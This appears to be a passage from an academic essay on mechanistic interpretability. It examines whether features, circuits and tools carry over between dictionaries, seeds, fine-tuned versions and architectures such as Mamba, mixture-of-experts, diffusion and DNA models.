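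The extent of the problem depends on the method. Autoencoders with a penalty on activity, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, were more stable than those that keep only the k most active features, like the one for GPT-4. Earlier studies had found that small dictionaries of the more stable kind shared over 90 per cent of their features. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion, but longer training increased it. The title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that extra data helps only up to a point, and its subtitle is "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

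Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Researchers could train several dictionaries and rely mainly on the features that recur, which would fit Kästner and Crook's emphasis on robust patterns. But this would leave out many understandable features.

### Several correct decompositions

Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should look for one true decomposition. They draw on explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. In biology, accounts of an organ and of its cells can both be correct, and which one matters more depends on what the biologist wants to know. The same may be true when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several more specific ones. The coarse and fine descriptions can both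 be useful, although researchers often treat the splitting as a defect. Williams and colleagues recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

This works well for descriptions at different levels. It helps less with the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the type of explanation fixed. If two accounts of a network predict different results for some intervention, researchers can run that intervention and reject at least one of them. If their predictions match for every possible intervention and input, an engineer loses nothing by using either. The difficult case is when their predictions match in every case researchers have tested but differ in untested cases that might arise.

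Observing a model's behaviour can help show which algorithm it uses. Williams and colleagues suggest mapping where the model fails, since different algorithms may fail in different ways. For instance, a model that averages over the text would have a special reason to go wrong on long lists, whereas one that counts opening brackets would not.

Pluralism partly fits Kästner and Crook's view, since they already hold that the relevant elements of a system depend on a person's goals. But if each purpose calls for its own decomposition, choosing one begins to resemble the divide-and-conquer strategy they criticize, in which people choose an explanation method to suit the context. The two still differ because several decompositions of one network must be consistent about the effects of the same interventions. Kästner and Crook can therefore still ask for coordinated research, but its result may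 be a set of connected accounts rather than one holistic explanation.

The problem is more serious for safety, because people need to know how a system will behave on untested inputs. Suppose a company has two explanations of why its model refuses dangerous requests. Both fit all the tests so far, but one implies that the model will refuse in every language and the other that it will refuse only in common ones. The company can't rely on refusals in rare languages just because one explanation predicts them, but it can use the disagreement to decide what to test next.

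## Whether findings carry over between models of the same architecture

Mechanistic research would yield much more for the effort if an explanation of one network also held for others. Kästner and Crook rely on this when they answer the objection that researchers can't study large models as quickly as companies build them. They think insights into one language model may well apply to others, in which case the research would justify the investment sooner than critics expect. If insights don't carry over, researchers have to start again with every model. The programme would then be case-specific too, with a separate explanation for each model instead of each output.

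Two networks with the same architecture may differ in size or have been trained from different seeds. A developer may also have fine-tuned one of them, which means training it further for a particular purpose.

### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different models, even when the models learn different tasks. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers, and a few simple features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

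They warned that similar activity isn't enough to show that two networks share a feature. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector will respond to many of the same photographs. Convincing evidence would show the same features in several layers of different networks, with the same weights between them.

If the hypothesis were true in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues compare the second case to a world where every species had a completely unrelated anatomy and biologists might study only humans and a few domestic animals. They also allow for a middle case, in which some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

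In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah puts the claim more strongly, saying that a second network is "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together". This can't be quite literal, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two neurons and move their weights with them, the network still computes the same function, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore that two networks have the same features and weights once we match up their neurons. A weaker form is that they solve a problem by the same general method but may differ in the details.

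### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Kästner and Crook base their optimism partly on the contravariance principle from Cao and Yamins's *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so two networks that both solve a hard task are likely to be similar.

Cao and Yamins stated the principle informally, to explain why artificial networks come to resemble brains. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a mathematical version. They consider two networks, A and B, and compare the sums z that the neurons of a layer compute before the nonlinear function. The networks are *weakly aligned* at that layer if a fixed linear map T and a constant a turn one set of sums into the other for every input x, without losing information:

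z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

A and B are *strongly aligned* if each neuron in A has its own partner in B with the same value, apart from a constant factor. This is normally a much stricter condition than alignment through T, because T may mix all the neurons together.

The first theorem says that weak alignment at two successive layers forces many neurons in the earlier layer to match exactly:

share of A's neurons with an exact partner ≥ m / d

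Here d is the number of neurons in A's layer. The difficulty of the task is measured by m, the smallest number of neurons the layer must use for the network to reach a given accuracy. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80 per cent have an exact partner.

The reason is that every ReLU produces a bend. Suppose the input is a single number x, and A has the neuron ReLU(x − 1) where B has ReLU(x − 2). The sums in the next layer then bend at x = 1 in A and at x = 2 in B. Rescaling these sums or adding a constant doesn't move the bends, so the next layers can be weakly aligned only if the bends are in the same places, which means the neurons match.

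A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared. It shows that the earlier layers are then strongly aligned, except in cases that make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weights. The theorem applies only to *minimal* networks, roughly those without redundant neurons. Yamins and Nayebi say researchers still have to find out whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional cases.

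Language models may not meet these conditions. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons consistently responded to the same inputs in all of them. This doesn't contradict the theorems, but it suggests that such models have far more neurons than their task requires. If the layer in the example had 200 neurons and the task still needed only 80, the theorem would guarantee partners for just 40 per cent of them. Hendrycks and Hiscott pointed out that language models also often keep working after losing whole layers, so they don't look minimal. Kästner and Crook say the principle applies to systems that perform complex tasks *efficiently*, which large language models may not do.

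Yamins and Nayebi expect transformers to align strongly with one another in their MLP neurons and attention heads, but only weakly in the residual stream, which carries information between these components. Two models could therefore hold the same information in the residual stream without matching on any single coordinate.

### What makes two circuits the same

Trott (2025) distinguishes idiographic claims, which describe one particular case, from general ones in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. "Head 5 in layer 3 of this model attends to the previous token" is idiographic. It can't become a general claim as it stands, because a head's number within its layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons. The layer is not arbitrary, however, and Trott suggests in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that earlier layers may deal with more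 superficial relations between words and later layers with more abstract ones.

He proposes five axes along which components of two models may correspond. His best example is the induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Barnaby Crook" and later contains "Barnaby" again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "Crook" also carries the information that "Barnaby" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Barnaby" attends to this position and makes "Crook" more likely as the next word.

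| Axis | Two components correspond if they | Induction heads, according to Trott |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Occur in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | form at a similar point in training | Follow similar trajectories |
| Positional | are in the same layer or at the same relative depth | Tend to be at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | Work with a previous-token head |
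| Configurational | occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations | No claim |

The relational match is weaker evidence than it looks, because working with a previous-token head is part of the definition of an induction head. The matches in timing and depth are better evidence, because induction heads in two models could have formed at quite different times and depths.

Trott thinks two circuits must at least match in function to count as the same, and that this is probably the only strict requirement. The other axes show how far the similarity extends. He also suggests that induction heads are so widespread because a language model has to predict the next token, and repeating earlier sequences is an obvious way to do that. We should therefore be careful about generalising from induction heads to components that deal with abstract human concepts, such as deception, which are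 less directly connected to the training task.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested two of his axes, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia, a family of English language models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. He studied four sizes, with about 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine seeds of each. He examined every model at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

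The models read sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, Trott calculated

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head at token i gives to the token before. The sum starts at the second token, since the first has nothing before it. If the shares in a five-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, the score is 0.85. Trott then took the highest-scoring head of each model at each checkpoint.

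In all four sizes, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the scores of all 36 models explained 95 per cent of the variance. The correlation between two models' trajectories averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and peaked higher. Trajectories also agreed more closely between larger models, which Trott thinks may fit the Platonic representation hypothesis that better models converge on similar representations.

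Some of this agreement is expected, because any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. The shared starting point is therefore more informative than the high correlations. The models also read the same number of tokens at each training step, about two million, so the experiment can't show whether the timing depends on the number of tokens or steps.

Trott concludes that the timing of the heads' appearance is systematic but their position is not. In the smallest models, the strongest heads formed in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign that the heads peaked in the middle layers, but little agreement overall.

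The experiment measured only attention patterns. A head may attend to the previous token without affecting the model's predictions, and Trott didn't delete or alter heads to check. Barez and colleagues require interventions, so by their standard he has shown that an attention pattern recurs, but not yet that a mechanism does. He deliberately chose a simple behaviour and closely related models, because general claims that failed even here would be unlikely to hold in harder cases.

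*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for a more complex ability. Heads that seem to help with ambiguous words began to form at similar points in training in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

### The same method with different details

Studies of small networks had already suggested that the weaker form of universality is closer to the truth. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations or reorderings. The networks all seemed to use one general method, which relies on the group's mathematical representations. But a group has several representations, and networks trained from different seeds learned different ones, in a different order. A researcher who had studied one network could therefore have described the next one's method, but not which representations it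 had learned.

Even the algorithm can vary between networks. In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied networks that do addition on a clock face, where 11 + 3 = 2. Some networks treated each number as an angle and added the angles. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face and used its direction from the centre to work out the answer. Small changes to the training settings or starting weights could decide which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel. All of them solved the task, which may have been too easy for the contravariance principle to rule out either algorithm.

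Results for language models are more encouraging, at least for simple tasks. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) tracks several circuits through the training of Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithms and the types of components involved tended to be the same across model sizes. During training, one head could replace another in the same role while the algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, and a circuit's size could fluctuate considerably during training. So a description such as "one type of head finds the name and another copies it" may still hold after further training, even when a list of the specific heads does not. However, researchers can only use a small model to study abilities it has, which is why they had to study the largest version of Chinchilla.

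### Attention heads after retraining

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether training the same architecture twice on the same data would produce the same attention heads. They trained 26 configurations of small language models from scratch, using 50 different seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers and five for each with 12 layers. The models ranged from seven million to 124 million parameters.

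To score a head h, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy and averaged the results. With N copies, the stability of the head is

S_h = (1/(N − 1)) Σ max s(h, h′)

The sum runs over the other copies, and the maximum over the heads h′ in the same layer of each one. The similarity s is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of the two heads on a fixed set of prompts. A stability of 1 means that every copy has a head with the same patterns.

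In one model with eight layers, the average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.7 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models, and the least similar to other heads in their layer. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens. Heads have few tokens to attend to in a short prompt, which probably accounts for some of the stability measured there. Two copies of a commercial model that processes long documents might therefore differ more than these scores suggest.

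Bali and colleagues also deleted heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers than in earlier ones. The correlations were small and noisy, but if the pattern is real, some of the heads that researchers most need to understand would be the hardest to find again in another copy of the model.

AdamW, a training method that limits the growth of the weights, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and had almost no effect on how well they predicted text. Developers who want findings to carry over could therefore choose training settings that make heads more stable.

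Bali and colleagues found the residual stream to be more stable than the attention heads, which fits Yamins and Nayebi's expectation that models share information there. However, they compared heads using the cosine similarity of attention patterns, and residual streams using centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the difference in stability comes from the models rather than the choice of measure.

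Models retrained with different random seeds don't even make exactly the same predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differ between seeds. The models first became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then, except for the smallest, slowly more alike again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase. Frequent words and function words, such as "the", converged more reliably than rare words and content words. These results concern outputs, so they can't show whether the mechanisms converge too. But they suggest that findings from tiny models may understate how similar larger ones are, and that what a model does with rare words is less likely to carry over.

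The large-scale organisation of a model may be more reproducible than its parts. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares maps of the internal structure of four small models trained from different seeds. The maps had very similar overall layouts, including a separate region for spaces and tokens like them, but they also had unexplained differences.

Most of these comparisons between seeds involve models with well under a billion parameters. Repeating them for a leading commercial model would require training it several times, and Trott points out that most developers don't publish different seeds or checkpoints. The models available to researchers also reflect commercial and research interests, so they aren't a representative sample of the models that could exist.

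### A base model and its fine-tuned version

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so more findings should carry over between the two than between models trained from different random seeds. This would also be more useful in practice, because developers often produce many versions from one base model.

In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box, and compared it with fine-tuned versions, including some tuned on mathematics. All the models used essentially the same circuit for the task. The fine-tuned models were better at it mainly because the circuit's components handled information about position more effectively. An explanation of the base model would therefore have been largely correct for the fine-tuned ones, but it couldn't have been used to work out how well they performed.

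Fine-tuning can also add new features to a model, which matters for safety because developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. To look for new features, researchers can train a *crosscoder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary for both the base and fine-tuned models, and check which features are active only in the fine-tuned one. In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues applied this method to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The usual training method made many features look unique to the chat model when both models had them. With a better training method, they found fewer false differences and some features that did seem specific to the chat model, including several related to refusals.

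The same problem affects comparisons between seeds, because even two dictionaries for the same model can differ in many of their features. So if a feature appears in one model's dictionary but not in another's, researchers can't conclude that the second model lacks it.

### Which findings researchers can reuse

General descriptions carry over best. If one language model has previous-token heads or induction heads, another of the same architecture probably has them too, and acquires them early in training. Researchers can be somewhat confident that two models use the same algorithm for a simple task, though networks trained on modular addition can learn different ones. They shouldn't expect the same head or neuron to perform a particular function in both models, and even the layer may differ. Between a base model and its fine-tuned version, functions are more likely to stay in the same heads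 and neurons, at least for abilities the base model already had.

An engineer who wants to change a model needs to know exactly which parts to change, so she can't simply copy an intervention from a model trained with a different seed. But she can reuse the procedure for finding those parts, as Hufe and colleagues did for the text-reading heads in their five CLIP models.

One could object that transfer will matter less as tools improve, since automatic methods could find the circuits in every new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, and in what respects, to make sense of the results. That's a good reason to study transfer as a scientific question, but it doesn't help Kästner and Crook's argument about resources, because automation that good would make the programme feasible even without transfer.

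For now, carrying findings over from another model saves researchers only some of the work. The study of curve detectors showed that confirming a hypothesis can take far longer than forming one. A finding from another model gives researchers a first hypothesis and perhaps a set of tests, but they still have to run those tests on the new model when safety depends on the answer.

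## Whether findings and methods carry over to other architectures

Kästner and Crook take their model case from a convolutional image classifier, but most mechanistic research now studies transformers, and the field may have to change architecture again. Researchers could then reuse their strategy of taking a network apart, assigning functions to the parts and putting the parts together again. They could also reuse tools, such as steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, or their findings, if the new networks contain the same mechanisms as the old ones. Success with one of these doesn't guarantee success with the others. For example, a tool can work on a new network that has different mechanisms.

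The strategy of taking a system apart carries over most easily, because biologists developed it for organisms and it assumes little about a network except that it has parts. For the same reason, its transfer doesn't prove much, since researchers can start to take any network apart but may not end up with an explanation.

### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet, four image classifiers that differ considerably in depth and in how their layers connect. The finding therefore holds for several designs. But all four slide small filters across an image, and detectors of edges and curves are an obvious first step for any network built that way.

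A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Attention lets distant patches exchange information from the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network information travels only a short way in each layer. In 2021 Maithra Raghu and colleagues found that the layers of vision transformers resemble one another more than those of convolutional networks, and that some early attention heads already combine information from the whole image. A year later, Amin Ghiasi and colleagues generated images that strongly activate neurons in vision transformers. As in convolutional networks, early layers responded to simple patterns and late ones to objects. This general progression seems to carry over, but neither study traced the weights behind a particular detector, the evidence Olah and colleagues said would be convincing.

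Written labels misled both the convolutional versions of CLIP that Goh and colleagues studied and the transformer versions that Hufe and colleagues studied. Researchers could learn from the first study which weakness to look for in transformers, but not which attention heads to switch off, because convolutional layers have none.

Barez and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may split into circuits more naturally than transformers do, because each filter processes only a small area of its input. They add that few large studies so far have examined circuits or superposition in modern convolutional networks.

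### How Mamba differs from a transformer

Mamba (2023) is a language model that replaces attention with a running memory. For each of many parallel channels, it keeps a short list of numbers, the state h, and updates it at every token:

h_t = A_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at token t, y_t is its output, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of A_t lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old state is kept. B_t determines what the token adds to the state, and C_t determines what the model reads out. The model calculates all three from the current token, so it can keep information about a name for longer than information about a less useful word. If an entry of A_t is always 0.9, 12 per cent of a token's contribution is left after 20 steps; if it is always 0.99, 82 per cent is left. Before this step, a small convolution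 mixes each token with the few tokens before it. Models of this type are called state-space models. RWKV, another recent design, also carries a state from token to token.

A transformer's attention head calculates an explicit weight for every pair of positions, so researchers can read off which positions the head drew on. Mamba never calculates such weights, and by the end of a sentence, the earlier words are mixed together in its state. Researchers can still reconstruct how much token s contributes to the output at token t by multiplying B_s by every A between the two positions and then by C_t. Ameen Ali and colleagues (2024) used this method to extract "hidden attention" matrices from Mamba. Unlike attention weights, the values in these matrices can be negative and don't add up to one. Each channel also has its own matrix, so a Mamba layer has far more matrices than a transformer layer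 has heads.

### Steering, lenses and probes in recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three tools on Mamba and RWKV, which they class as recurrent neural networks. For steering, they compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same text. They also compared an RWKV model with a version of Llama 2, both with about 7 billion parameters.

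Paulo and his co-authors calculated steering vectors as in representation engineering and measured their effect on multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour. In Mamba, steering changed the probability of the targeted answer by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM. For some behaviours, such as refusing requests or telling users what they want to hear, it had little effect in either model. Steering had a weaker but more consistent effect on RWKV than on Llama 2. The researchers had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because they compress all earlier input into one state. Adding a vector to that state worked, but combining it with ordinary steering increased the effect only slightly.

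The second tool, the *tuned lens*, shows which next word a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A simpler version, the logit lens, feeds the activations h at layer ℓ directly into the model's output step. The tuned lens first adjusts them:

prediction at layer ℓ = output step(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Researchers train the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ (unrelated to the A and B in Mamba's equations) to bring the prediction close to the model's final one. As in transformers, the predictions in Mamba and RWKV improved steadily from layer to layer, and the tuned lens did better than the simpler version throughout. Paulo and colleagues had good reason to expect this, since the method only needs each layer to add something to a running total, which happens in all these architectures.

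For the third test, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 tasks so that the models answered correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained simple classifiers on activations from only the easy questions with Alice to predict the correct answer, and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best method scored 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the average score across methods was close to chance in both models.

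These three tools carry over to recurrent models fairly well, but none of them requires knowing how information gets from one word to another, which is where the architectures differ most. Paulo and colleagues left out circuit analysis and recommended it for future work.

### Where Mamba recalls facts

Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau (2024) studied where Mamba recalls facts. They disturbed the part of a prompt that names the subject, then restored single internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer. The states that mattered most were at the last token of the subject in the middle layers and at the end of the prompt in later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers.

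They also edited facts with ROME, a method developed for transformers. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where v picks out the subject and u supplies the new fact. In transformers, researchers usually apply it to an MLP. Mamba has no separate MLP blocks, so they tried the edit on the matrices that carry information into and out of each Mamba layer, and found places where it worked.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba" concludes that Mamba and a transformer of similar size have much in common when they recall facts. This is evidence that information passes through the two models in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they store facts in the same way, because an edit can succeed in a place where the model didn't originally store the fact.

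### A circuit for names in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a task that researchers had already explained how GPT-2, a small transformer, performs. In their version, a sentence introduces three friends, two of whom give an object to somebody, and the model has to name the third. The Mamba model they tested, which has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, got about 96 per cent of these sentences right.

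They began with the swap test, replacing activations with those from a sentence containing a different name, and found that layers 0 and 39 mattered most. To find out which layers have to move information between words, they disrupted this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always the first they restored. Every set of restored layers also included layer 15, but only 18 per cent of the sets included layer 0.

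Layer 39 uses its convolution to shift each name one position forward before storing it in the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why, but they used the finding to change the model's answer. They averaged the layer's activations for each name, then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another at the shifted position. The model switched to the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. Averages from any of the first three names in the sentence were interchangeable, but those from a name's second mention were much less so, which means some earlier layer must mark repeated names.

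Intervention methods carry over too. Two automatic tools for finding circuits in transformers also worked on Mamba, and the resulting circuit was correct on 88 per cent of new sentences.

It is less clear whether the mechanism carries over. In GPT-2, some attention heads detect which name occurs twice, others stop the model from attending to it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the end. In Mamba, layer 39 also moves information to the end of the sentence. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso haven't worked out how earlier layers mark the repeated names or how later layers turn the result into an answer, so we can't tell whether Mamba uses the same method. They also found that one of the four positions in the convolution always had a weight of zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. Any account of this circuit will therefore include an accident of one model family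 as well as more general features of the architecture.

### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small Mamba model and a small Pythia transformer, ran both models on the same text and looked for a partner for each feature. If f_i is the activity of a feature in one model and g_j that of a feature in the other, the score for feature i is the highest correlation it has with any partner:

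s_i = max_j corr(f_i, g_j)

They concluded that most features have a similar counterpart in the other model. Taking the best of thousands of possible partners raises every score somewhat, so the results can only be interpreted against a baseline. The correlation also shows only that two features are active on the same words. They may still be different features, as with Olah and colleagues' fur and dog-body detectors.

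They therefore looked at a circuit too. Mamba can continue a sequence that it has seen before, as transformers do with induction heads, and the circuit that does this has a similar structure in both. The one systematic difference they noticed is that Mamba stores information about a word at the next word's position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift in a larger Mamba model on a different task. A transformer has to learn a previous-token head to move information one position forward, but Mamba's convolution includes the preceding words by design. The two architectures may well solve this problem through the same steps, using different components.

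This finding is the best evidence from Mamba that mechanisms transfer, but it concerns a simple ability that almost any language model needs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers have confirmed universality only in toy models and for specific tasks, and that the results may not apply to larger, more advanced architectures.

### Mixtures of experts, diffusion and DNA

Some design changes within the transformer family also cause problems for interpretability tools. Many recent language models use a *mixture of experts*, which replaces each MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that replacing an activation in such a model may change which experts the routers pick in later layers. If the output changes, researchers can't easily tell whether the activation carried relevant information or only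 affected which experts were picked.

Researchers studying a mixture-of-experts model could hold the router's choices fixed during an experiment, much as attribution graphs hold attention fixed, but they would learn nothing about why the router chose those experts. Automatic searches are also difficult because a router that picks eight out of 256 experts has about 400 trillion possible selections in a single layer.

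Diffusion models, which make most AI-generated images, start with noise and remove a little at each step. Berk Tinaz and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on such a model and found interpretable features. They could use these features to predict the rough layout of the picture even before the first step was complete. Changing features early on altered the layout, while late changes affected only fine texture. Sparse autoencoders thus carried over to this model, but a feature's role depended on when it was active, a question that doesn't come up for InceptionV1. Some language models also use diffusion and fill in words at several positions at once. Many studies of transformers measure behaviour by the predicted next word, so researchers would need a different measure for these models.

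Results for vision-language models are closer to those for ordinary transformers, probably because most of these models contain one. Clement Neo and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. Removing the tokens for the part of an image that showed an object reduced the model's accuracy at naming it by more than 70 per cent. In the later layers, the model gathered information about the object at the last token of the prompt, as text-only models do when they recall facts.

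Evo 2 (2025), a model trained on DNA, provides a test further from language. It consists mostly of convolutional layers, with some attention. Its developers and their collaborators used a sparse autoencoder to find features for known biological structures, including the boundaries between the coding and non-coding stretches of genes. A sparse autoencoder only needs activations, so it isn't surprising that it runs on such a model. It's more impressive that the features match structures biologists had already discovered. These features are also easier to check than a proposed feature for deception, because biologists have independent evidence of where genes begin and end.

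### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If all good models end up representing the world in the same way, the choice of architecture may not matter much. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They expect fewer representations to remain possible as models have to solve more tasks, which resembles Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle. They also think that large models are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

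To measure similarity, they take n items, such as photographs with captions. For each item i, they find its k nearest neighbours according to one network, N_A(i), and according to the other, N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose a language model places the caption of a harbour photograph closest to ten other captions, and an image model places the photograph itself closest to ten other photographs. If two of those ten captions describe photographs among the other ten, the score for the harbour is 0.2. The networks can have different numbers of neurons, since the method only compares which items are neighbours.

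Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models also agreed more with image models, although the language models had learned only from text. The highest score between a language model and an image model was about 0.16, which means that more than eight out of ten nearest neighbours differed. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 items and ten neighbours each. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects strong similarity with some noise or weak similarity. The language and image models were all transformers, so the comparison tests whether different kinds of data lead to similar representations but doesn't test the effect of different architectures.

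Later studies have narrowed the claim. Laure Ciernik and colleagues (2024) found that two image models can look similar on one set of pictures and much less similar on another, and that what the models were trained to do strongly affects how stable their similarity is. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that some measures give larger networks higher scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, measures that compare the overall shape of two representations lost much of their apparent convergence, but measures of which items are neighbours still showed agreement.

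Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't show that two networks work in the same way. Suppose two networks read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s is odd. The first keeps a switch in its state and flips it each time it reads a 1. The second uses attention to find the share of 1s, multiplies it by the string's length to get the number of 1s, and checks whether that number is odd. If their final layers have identical activations, one for odd strings and another for even strings, every similarity measure will give those layers a perfect score. But the networks would fail differently. The second might go wrong on very long strings, where a single 1 barely changes the share. The first could handle any length, but a single missed flip would make its answer wrong.

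For Kästner and Crook's purposes, the computation matters more than the representation, because the computation determines how a network handles unusual inputs. Similar representations are still useful. If two networks represent the same things, researchers know what to look for in the second one, even if they have to work out separately how it computes them.

### From models to systems

The transfer studies all concern single networks, but people mostly use systems that contain one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a language model as a network that takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token. A system adds at least a rule for choosing a token from those probabilities, and often tools, automatic prompts or other models. Mechanistic explanations in their sense are about the model, so such explanations may not be enough to explain what a system does.

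A model that writes out long reasoning bases each new token on those it has already written, so a small difference early on can change everything that follows. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 200 steps without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time. If it regularly checks its earlier steps, it may do much better. An explanation of a single step would be the same in both cases.

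Tools cause a different problem. A feature in the model may stand for something like "the customer's balance is in the notes file". Researchers could understand that feature perfectly without learning what the balance is, because that information is stored outside the model.

With several agents, complete knowledge of each one may not be enough to explain what they do together. In 2011 a book about flies was on sale on Amazon for more than 23 million dollars because two sellers used automatic pricing. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Both rules are easy to understand, but neither alone explains the price. Anyone who knew both rules, and knew that the programs were responding to each other, could have calculated that the price would rise by about 27 per cent each round.

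The example suggests that systems need an explanation of the same type at a higher level, with whole models as the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field settled on studying models largely by historical accident, and they see room for a new field that studies systems. Kästner and Crook's research strategy could carry over to such a field, though most of the tools for looking inside a network would not.

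### One method for every architecture

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) lists ten requirements for a good interpretation method, one of which is that it should apply to every neural network architecture and every kind of data. The paper proposes a method that treats a neuron's activations as reasons for or against a statement, such as "this image shows a 3".

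To apply it, they run the network on a sample of inputs, which all start with equal weight. An input on which the neuron has activation a then has its weight multiplied by e^a. The strength of the neuron as a reason for the statement is

strength = ½ log (odds of the statement afterwards / odds before)

With two pictures of a 3 and two of other digits, the odds start at one to one. If the neuron's activation is 2 for each 3 and 0 for the others, the odds become e² to one and the strength is 1.

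Hornischer and Leitgeb tried their method on a small convolutional network, on networks for tabular data and on a language model with half a billion parameters. In the language model, they changed the ten neurons that counted most strongly for or against classifying a film review as positive. This turned 97.9 per cent of the correct "positive" classifications into "negative", and a similar change in the other direction worked 98.6 per cent of the time. They made these changes in the last layer, just before the output, where the model has probably already done most of its computation. The results therefore show that the neurons affect the classification, but not how the model reaches it. Hornischer and Leitgeb leave open whether their method can identify circuits.

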